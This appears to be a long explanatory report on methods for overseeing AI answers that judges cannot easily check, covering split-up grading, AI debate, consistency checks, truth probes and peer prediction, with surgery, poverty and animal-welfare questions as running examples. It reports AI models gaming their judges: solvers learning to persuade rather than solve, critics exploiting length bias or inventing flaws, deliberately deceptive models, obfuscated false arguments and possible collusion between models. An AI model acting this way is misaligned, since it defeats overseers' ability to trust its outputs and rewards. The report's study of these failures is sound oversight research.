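The method requires someone to specify the steps in advance, and on every step the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded responses with warning signs, such as bad formatting, partly to avoid shared errors. The Towers of Hanoi suits the method because people have long known how to solve it. There is no agreed list of steps for deciding about surgery, and on some steps a common mistake may be more likely than the right answer.

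For some questions, a judge can get one part wrong and still answer correctly, as when five separate studies support a conclusion and the judge misreads one. But *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025), which had models split problems and merge the partial solutions, found that errors in a part often carried over into the whole, although the system recovered from some of them.

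### When a part is still a matter of judgement

The strongest recent evidence for splitting judgements comes from models that grade other work. *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi, 2026) compared a model that checked a long list of criteria all at once with the same model checking them in small groups. The paper measured agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

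On an attempt to replicate a research paper, graded on 116 criteria, a single check scored 0.60, and dividing the criteria among smaller checks raised the score to 0.79. The single check still scored 0.60 when given as much computing as all the smaller checks combined. A weaker model that divided the criteria scored 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a stronger model that didn't. On legal documents graded by lawyers, the gain from dividing was smaller, from 0.61 to 0.66.

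Finer splitting was not always better. In one comparison, groups of 32 criteria scored 0.86, while single criteria scored only 0.73. Splitting the list also helped little or not at all when the model could check each item by reading it directly, or when the list was short enough for the model to handle.

The medical test is closest to the surgery question. Specialists in medical evidence have already split "is this trial biased?" into 22 standard questions, which experts had answered for 187 trials. Asking one question at a time raised the weakest model's agreement with the experts from 0.34 to 0.42. Two stronger models did not improve, and neither scored above 0.47 with any grouping of the questions. Splitting made the problem more orderly, but each of the 22 questions still required judgement. Some of the disagreement may also come from mistakes in the experts' answers, since the score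 measures only agreement.

However far we split the surgery question, some parts remain hard to check. A judge can look up how often patients report a complication, but someone must still decide whether the patients in the trial resemble this one, and only the patient can decide how many years without glasses are worth a small risk of lasting harm. Splitting the question about eating animals gives us some factual parts, such as what a hen can feel, but we must still decide how much its suffering counts. At least one part of the poverty question is also hard to check, because it asks what would have happened without the policy, which nobody can observe.

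### When nobody sees the whole

In Akinwande's tests, the researchers divided only the list of things to check and gave the model the complete document in every call. Ought's judges saw only fragments, which caused some of their mistakes.

One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from details scattered through the review but not from any short quotation. Another review suggested that a film was good by describing scene after scene, though no single sentence conveyed much praise.

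Ought also found arguments whose steps looked sound but did not support the conclusion. One claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims said that the film was political, that the reviewer stressed its politics, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the opposing expert couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation could show that a link between the claims was missing.

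Language models also make mistakes when combining the parts. Reppert and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which models gave the wrong final answer to about 40% of the questions whose subquestions they had all answered correctly. Those models are now very old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. But voting on the parts would not remove this kind of error, because it occurs even when every part is right.

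A judge that sees only a small part of a source may find almost as many errors as it would with all of it. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what a model saw when it looked for errors in other models' answers. In one case, a user had asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant had replied that the passages it had found did not say. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it saw only this reply, but when it also saw the passages, it pointed out that they gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing passages. But a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source.

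This supports Ought's hope that a judge can work from a small extract, provided it is the right one. Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, selected the text closest to the claims in the answer. That works when a passage contradicts the answer outright, but it would be a poor way to find the scattered details that showed the activists were adults, or a complication that neither adviser had mentioned. They report that most of the numerical predictions they made from their theory failed, so their measurements are a better guide than their explanation.

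Bowkis and colleagues consider it unclear whether methods like factored evaluation work on fuzzy research tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also leaves open which tasks people can usefully split.

For the surgery question, one judge might correctly find that the operation can leave eyes dry, and another that this patient already has dry eyes and works at a screen all day. Neither fact would decide the matter alone. Somebody has to connect them, and that takes much of the knowledge the patient went to an expert for.

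## Does it help a judge to hear two AI systems argue?

A patient deciding about LASIK may never notice a risk that an adviser leaves out. A rival adviser might notice it, and would have a reason to mention it if that would win the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems on this principle in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

In one version of debate, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train a model by having it debate copies of itself, much as programs have learned Go by playing against themselves. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer, because the model should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

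Suppose two AI systems debate where a judge should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. The Alaska system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali system replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither system can change the judge's mind. The judge has heard one line of argument and nothing about beaches or prices. Irving and colleagues hoped that a single line of argument chosen by two strong opponents would be good evidence about the arguments the judge didn't hear, just as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game.

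Whether hearing two AI systems argue helps a judge depends on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The paper argues that only experiments can show where this holds, and reports a small one. A program that could see six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly, and 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal.

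### How far a weak judge could get in theory

Irving and colleagues also offered a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. This judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, even if slow to find, when one system shows it an answer. If two systems debate in front of it, it can settle any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. This class of problems is called PSPACE.

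Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can help a judge. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims there are 170 and Bob disputes it. Alice must say how many lie below 500 and how many above. Her two figures have to add up to 170, so at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, perhaps whether 91 is prime, and the judge only has to check that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes below a billion, about 30 rounds are enough. If Alice's original count is correct, she can split it truthfully each time, and Bob has no false figure to point to.

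The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues described it as only an analogy for real systems debating before human judges.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the assumption about computing power. In the 2018 version, an honest system might need an exponential number of steps to win, which no real system could perform on a large problem. Under the newer rules, an honest system can win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. A person makes only a fixed number of judgements, however long the problem is. To check a long legal contract, for example, a rater might need to read only a few sentences.

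These rules work only if the systems can write out reasoning that careful people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. They allow for random variation in human judgements, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that they also treat those judgements as defining the right answer. A perfect debate judged by nineteenth-century physicists could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that light travels through the aether.

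### A false step that nobody can find

Suppose an AI system defends the claim that LASIK will pay for itself with a 200-step calculation that contains one mistake. Its opponent has estimated the cost another way and knows the conclusion is false, but cannot find the mistake. The system that wrote the calculation may not know where it is either. The judge has time to check only one step, and if the opponent picks that step at random, it has a 1 in 200 chance of picking the faulty one. If it picks any other step, the judge finds that step sound and the false claim wins. The judge could refuse to believe any argument too long to check, but would then reject sound long arguments too.

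Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. False arguments of this kind are easier to write than to refute, so they are a counterexample to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The prime-counting game avoids the problem only because Bob can count the primes in any range himself.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as a remedy in 2025. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes its aim as reducing the risk from arguments that are persuasive but hard for a judge to evaluate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The estimator can therefore express doubt without naming the faulty step. If it gives each of the 200 steps a 99.5% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance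 that all are right is only about 37%. The protocol's guarantees are theoretical, and the experiments described below used simpler kinds of debate.

### What happened when people judged debates

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In many studies, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer will be right about half the time.

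The early results depended on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage of text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge but let the debaters quote from it, and judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser. Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same in 2024 with AI models as debaters, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues hid nothing from the judge, also in 2024, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge assess it. Debate could still help a patient who hasn't read the clinical trials, as long as the debaters have to quote them accurately.

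Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can change a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single copy assigned to defend one of the statements.

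The study had 507 human judges in five set-ups. Among those who read a debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Among those who heard a single adviser, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

The rise after debate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but judges who had read a debate were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also started 10 points below the judges who heard a single adviser, so they had more room to improve. The two groups finished about 9 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them.

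Judges were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61.3% of answers were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of answers given with at least 75 out of 100 confidence. A judge who is unsure after a debate could therefore decline to decide. However, researchers could establish this only because they had the correct answers, and a patient deciding about surgery has no similar record showing how far to trust their own confidence.

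### What happened when models judged debates

A developer who needs millions of judgements will probably use a model as the judge, and the results with model judges were mixed. The table shows the accuracy of three models to which Carro and colleagues had assigned no beliefs.

| Judge | What it heard | Before | After | Likely to be more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
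| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | Not clearly |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and most of these facts had probably been in the larger models' training data. The researchers also told some models to hold false beliefs. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 answered correctly 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, so hearing both sides did not correct the belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same instruction, from 3.5% to 20.2%.

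Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a second model of the same kind said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged the solution. The single adviser defended whatever answer it had come up with and was not forced to argue for something false, which makes it a fairer comparison for debate than Carro's adviser. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

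Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic claimed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a judge that gained nothing, did less checking when it heard a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time without a critic and 16–31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible, and a patient who cannot test either surgeon's claims would also have to rely on testimony.

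Most of the benefit came from the judge endorsing fewer wrong answers. Endorsing a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake if the judge supplies the reward in training, because it teaches the model that a bad answer is good. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds changed very few verdicts, so a developer might get most of the benefit from a single criticism. Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers first measure whether the critic outperforms the judge on the task, but this requires an answer key.

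### Training models to debate

The improvement in judges' verdicts might not last once a model is trained to get favorable ones. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, people became worse at spotting a model's errors after it had been trained for human approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this when the judge is another model.

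The Google DeepMind team trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition-style maths problems. In the debate version, the model played both solver and critic. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

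Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to persuade the judge instead of solving more problems, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, both the judge and the solver stayed accurate for much longer.

| Training on new maths problems | Highest accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
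| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with an answer key. The gain was only 2 points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge's errors. The judge favoured length, so in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

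When the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first, the critic often invented flaws. Letting the solver reply restored some of the judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that replies add almost nothing, probably because their models had not been trained to beat the judge.

A further test by Kenton and colleagues bears on the hope that truth has an advantage, because knowing the right answer was not enough to persuade the judge. The researchers trained a critic with the answer key. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was correct, but it improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge was stubborn or gave noisy feedback.

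### Would a jury be harder to fool?

Debaters might learn a judge's weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that dishonest debaters can win when judges make systematic errors, and that a jury of judges with different weaknesses may reduce this risk. As with any vote, the jury would help less if its members made the same errors.

Carro and colleagues tested debate with both human and model judges. When they combined the human judges' choices into group votes that gave more weight to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it, the best human result in the study. Discussion among the judges produced no gain beyond that from reading the debate.

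Juries of models did not become significantly more accurate when they grew from three to seven members. In juries made of copies of the same model, members in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and they gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. With seven members, 16.5% of minority judges with the right answer abandoned it, while 8.6% of those with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed juries, whose members had different models and different invented personalities, 11.1% abandoned a right answer and 27.8% corrected a wrong one, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This favours diversity, but the study cannot show whether the different models or the different personalities helped. The debaters were also not trained to fool a jury, so the study did not test the danger that juries are meant to reduce.

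### Questioning one system instead of hearing two

Most chatbot users hear from only one system, and they can ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) sets out when this questioning would justify accepting an answer. An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier, who asks for particular details and checks them. The questioner gives no credit for a persuasive explanation and counts only checks that a false claim has a known chance of failing.

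The paper's example is a conference timetable that a model claims has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, picks one at random and compares the entries with the original records. If there are J requirements and the timetable has a clash, a random pick finds it with a probability of at least 1/J. If the organiser does each check correctly with probability c, a faulty timetable passes n checks with a probability of at most

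(1 − c/J)^n

Suppose a timetable has 100 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks requirements at random and judges each correctly 90% of the time would need 332 checks to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. After 20 checks, the chance is still 83%. More checks also give the organiser more chances to reject a good timetable by mistake. If every mistake led to a rejection, only 12% of good timetables would survive 20 checks.

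Some tasks need far fewer steps to check. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, the organiser can use a quick random test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Under assumed figures for human reliability, five such tests limit the chance of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for redoing the multiplication with the same total effort. Nobody has tested these figures on people.

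In simulations, one model questioned another without following the prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On the much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of the wrong answers unchanged but only 25.0% of the right ones. The questioning helped on GPQA but not on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions were probably too hard for the weaker model to check.

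The method could help with parts of the surgery question, such as whether a summary matches the trials it cites. It cannot show whether the trials were sound, and the paper's guarantees do not cover contested judgements.

### Debates about questions with no known answer

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed those answers to measure whether the judges improved. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective truth to anchor the debate, a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that critics would also help with fuzzy tasks, for example by pointing out a hidden assumption in a research proposal.

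The results may not carry over to questions that cannot be verified, because the successful debates led to something the judge could check, such as a single number, a quotation or an input that makes a program fail. Irving and colleagues noted this condition in 2018, giving the example that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

A debate about LASIK would partly meet the condition. One system could reveal a complication that the other had left out, and the patient could look it up. In a debate about poverty in 2060, a critic could expose a false statistic or a misleading comparison with an earlier policy. But neither side could show the judge what would happen without the policy, so the judge would still have to choose between two forecasts.

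The question about eating animals is even harder. Once the debate reached how much a hen's suffering counts, the judge would have to rely on their existing moral views or on whichever argument had swayed them. We cannot learn from the experiments whether a judge swayed in this way is any closer to the truth.

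## Can truth be recognised without an answer key?

A debate still needs a judge. Some researchers have tried to do without one by looking for signs that usually accompany truth. True statements never contradict one another, for example, and people who know an answer can often predict the mistakes of people who don't. A method that uses such a sign can run on any question, including one about 2060, but it detects only the sign, which false answers can also have.

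### Contradictions between forecasts

Suppose a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. We can tell before the election that at least one figure is wrong, because the two must add up to 100%.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built a general test on this idea. The tester asks a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then looks for answers that break that relation. They tried the test on two OpenAI models and counted the cases that broke a relation by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

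| Rule | GPT-3.5 broke it | GPT-4 broke it |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals such as the number of people who have climbed Everest never fall over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are now very old, but the test also finds inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. Fluri and colleagues turned or mirrored the board in 200,000 positions without pawns, where such a change cannot affect who should win. In 0.6% of them, Leela's evaluation moved by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

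A contradiction can also be measured in money. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets. With the two 60% forecasts, a gambler can sell the model two bets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the candidate wins and another that pays $1 if the candidate loses. Whatever happens, the gambler collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, for a profit of 20 cents on two $1 bets, or 10 cents per dollar staked. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti shows that one exists exactly when the probabilities contradict one another.

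Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, with each question in a separate session. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the profit tenfold.

How consistently models follow the rules of probability depends on the rule. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two simple rules, one of which was that an outcome cannot be likelier than another outcome it implies. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a harder one, the law of total probability. Suppose that 10% of patients have dry eyes before surgery, and that complications affect 30% of them and 5% of everyone else. The overall complication rate must then be 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%, so a model that accepts those figures but gives 15% has made a mistake somewhere.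 Of seven leading models, two gave overall rates that were, on average, within about 2 percentage points of the rate their other answers implied, and three were persistently inconsistent. For every model, a large gap between the two rates was a sign of inaccurate answers.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared models' scores on ten such rules with the accuracy of their forecasts once the outcomes were known. On one set of questions, the correlation reached 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities. For the rule about opposites, it was only 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another. Part of the link exists because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

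Andrews and Sarkar also found that the more consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the differences in accuracy were small. The models' Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Removing contradictions from a model's answers does not reliably remove the errors. Paleka and colleagues made a model's forecasts more consistent with one another but saw no reliable gain in accuracy. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but breaks the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A large set of rules is therefore harder to satisfy by accident than a single one.

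Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both accuracy and consistency. They had GPT-5.1 forecast a question along with related ones, such as its opposite. When they asked a language model to reconcile the answers, the contradictions vanished but the Brier score, a measure of forecast error, rose by 4%. They then trained a small model to reconcile the forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one, which cut the Brier score by 9.3% and the contradictions by 82–90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score fell by only 2.7%. But the training used the real outcomes of past questions, so it depended on an answer key.

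Consistency checks suit the poverty question because we can run them today. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on forecasts for 2028. If a model rates poverty as more likely to be below 5% in 2060 than below 10%, it has certainly made a mistake. But the checks will pass a model that assigns 100% probability to one absurd future, because its forecasts don't contradict each other.

### Searching inside a model

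A language model turns each text it processes into long lists of numbers. If it keeps track of which statements are true, some pattern in those numbers should distinguish true statements from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to look for this pattern without using any correct answers.

The researchers turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No", and recorded the model's numbers for both. A small program, called a probe, converts the numbers into a probability that each statement is true. If p is the probability for the "Yes" statement and q the probability for the "No" statement, training adjusts the probe to minimise

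loss = (p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by answering 50% every time.

| p ("Yes" is true) | q ("No" is true) | First term | Other term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
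| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bottom two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so somebody still has to work out which end of the scale means "true". Even so, across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

Other features besides truth behave this way. Suppose every text mentions the opinion of someone called Alice. A probe that detects her opinion could give p = 1 and q = 0 when she says yes, and the reverse when she says no. Its loss would be 0 even if Alice were always wrong. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that other features fit the formula as well as knowledge does, and reported experiments where probes learned to detect a character's opinion instead of the right answer. The reporter in the diamond example that predicts what people believe would also pass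 this test.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains where the method goes wrong. The method first removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, which is that one contains "Yes" and the other "No". It then assumes that the next most prominent difference is truth, but that difference may be something else.

### Answers that predict one another

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) works with a model's answers instead of its internal numbers. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with a pile of unmarked items, such as proposed solutions to maths problems. The model labels each one correct or incorrect, trains on most of the labels, and uses what it has learned to relabel the rest. After many rounds, each label should be easy to predict from the others. The quantity to maximise is

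the sum, over all items, of log P(this label | this item and all the other labelled items)

Labelling everything "correct" would make the labels very predictable, so the method also enforces simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right.

On checking maths solutions, spotting common misconceptions and judging chatbots' replies, the method matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from crowds of human workers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests that the method works by finding the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. It succeeds when the model's predictions already approximate the process that produced the data well.

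The same theory shows how a model could choose a coherent falsehood. A model that had read only physics written before 1887 might be given three statements: light travels through an aether, the Earth moves through the aether, and a sensitive instrument could detect the movement. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for each statement once it has accepted the other two, the log probabilities add up to 3 × log 0.9, or about −0.32. Rejecting all three is correct, but the old texts would make that combination far less probable, so the model would label all three true.

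Developers also cannot choose which idea the method finds. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* could not teach a model an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, because nothing in pretraining had made that idea stand out. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that the labels follow whichever feature is most prominent to the model. In a collection of political claims, a claim's political leaning was more prominent than its accuracy. Methods that learn from easy questions with known answers had the same weakness. A developer trying to detect true claims about a policy's effect on poverty might therefore detect left-wing and right-wing opinions instead.

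### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Economists and psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models, because they wanted to reward people for honest answers that nobody could mark. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a method he called a Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

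log(share of people who gave it ÷ average share that people predicted)

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn further points for accurate predictions. The rule favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who loved a film expects more people to have loved it than someone who hated it does. From that person's point of view, the group as a whole is likely to underestimate how popular the film is, so the honest answer has the best expected score.

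Prelec and colleagues later used the same comparison to choose between answers. Their best-known question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and expect 80% of people to agree. The other 35 say no but expect 70% of people to say yes, because they know how common the mistake is.

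| Answer | Share who gave it | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 76% | −0.16 |
| No | 35% | 23% | +0.42 |

A majority vote gets the question wrong. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular, meaning that more people gave it than the group expected.

The rule needs a minority who know the answer and also know why others miss it. A few surgeons who have read a new study might be such a minority, but nobody knows how much poverty there will be in 2060. The rule can also favour a fringe belief over the truth. If 10% of a group think the Moon landings were faked and the group expects only 5% to think so, the false answer is surprisingly popular.

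### Forecasts that will never have an outcome

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2021) designed reciprocal scoring for forecasts that can never be checked. Two groups of skilled forecasters forecast the same question separately, and each forecaster earns more for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Since the groups cannot coordinate, each group's best guide to the other's forecast is the evidence both can see.

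When Karger and colleagues tried this on questions that did have outcomes, it produced forecasts about as accurate as rewarding accuracy did. They also used it to estimate how many lives various COVID-19 policies would save, which, like the poverty question, depends on what would have happened without the policy. But if both groups share a mistaken assumption about how such policies work, they will predict each other perfectly and collect the full reward.

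There is little evidence that anyone can forecast forty years ahead, whatever the reward. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Two groups of border specialists might have agreed closely without being any more accurate than generalists.

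### Training models by peer prediction

Prelec's method belongs to a family called peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used it to train language models. Two models, A and B, answer the same question. A third model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of B's answer before and after reading A's. The score for A is

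log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

Suppose the question is about the most common side effect of LASIK. The weak model initially gives a 50% chance that B will name dry eyes, and B does. If A explains how the surgery dries the eyes and the estimate rises to 80%, A scores log(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 0.47. A vague answer that leaves the estimate at 50% scores 0, and a misleading one that lowers it to 20% scores −0.92.

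The method relies on people who solve a problem knowing more about others' answers than people who fail it. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who fails it cannot easily predict a better solver's answer.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They first made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of the model, one of them told to deceive, and scored the answers with the help of a model that had only 135 million parameters. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones restored most of its lost accuracy. Using an ordinary judge model instead restored less, even though the judge had 7 billion parameters.

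In a separate test, judge models did worse than random guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. This matters for any developer who has to supervise a model stronger than all the available judges.

The training seems to have restored knowledge the model already had, since it had little effect on models that nobody had trained to deceive. It encourages a model to report what it believes, but that belief can still be false.

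The method's main theorem also assumes that all the models start with the same expectations about how answers relate to one another. Qiu and colleagues relax this assumption by showing that a large and varied enough group will do. They prove that no model gains by lying when the others are honest, and that no other stable arrangement scores higher than honesty. But a dishonest arrangement could score equally well. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the scoring model accounted for the swap, the answers would predict one another just as well. Qiu and colleagues leave such collusion largely to future research.

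### Asking the same model again

The easiest sign of truth to check is whether a model gives the same answer when asked again. Repeating a question exposes guesses, because they vary, but not misconceptions. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked each model every question three more times. DeepSeek Flash got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three repeats gave the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 got eight wrong, and the same happened on two of them.

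The models' stated confidence was a better guide to correctness than agreement was. Meyer and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Stated confidence reached 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, while agreement reached 0.77 and 0.79. These figures are rough because there were so few wrong answers. Rewording the request for a confidence score while keeping the answer the same also moved 4–9% of the scores across an 80% threshold.

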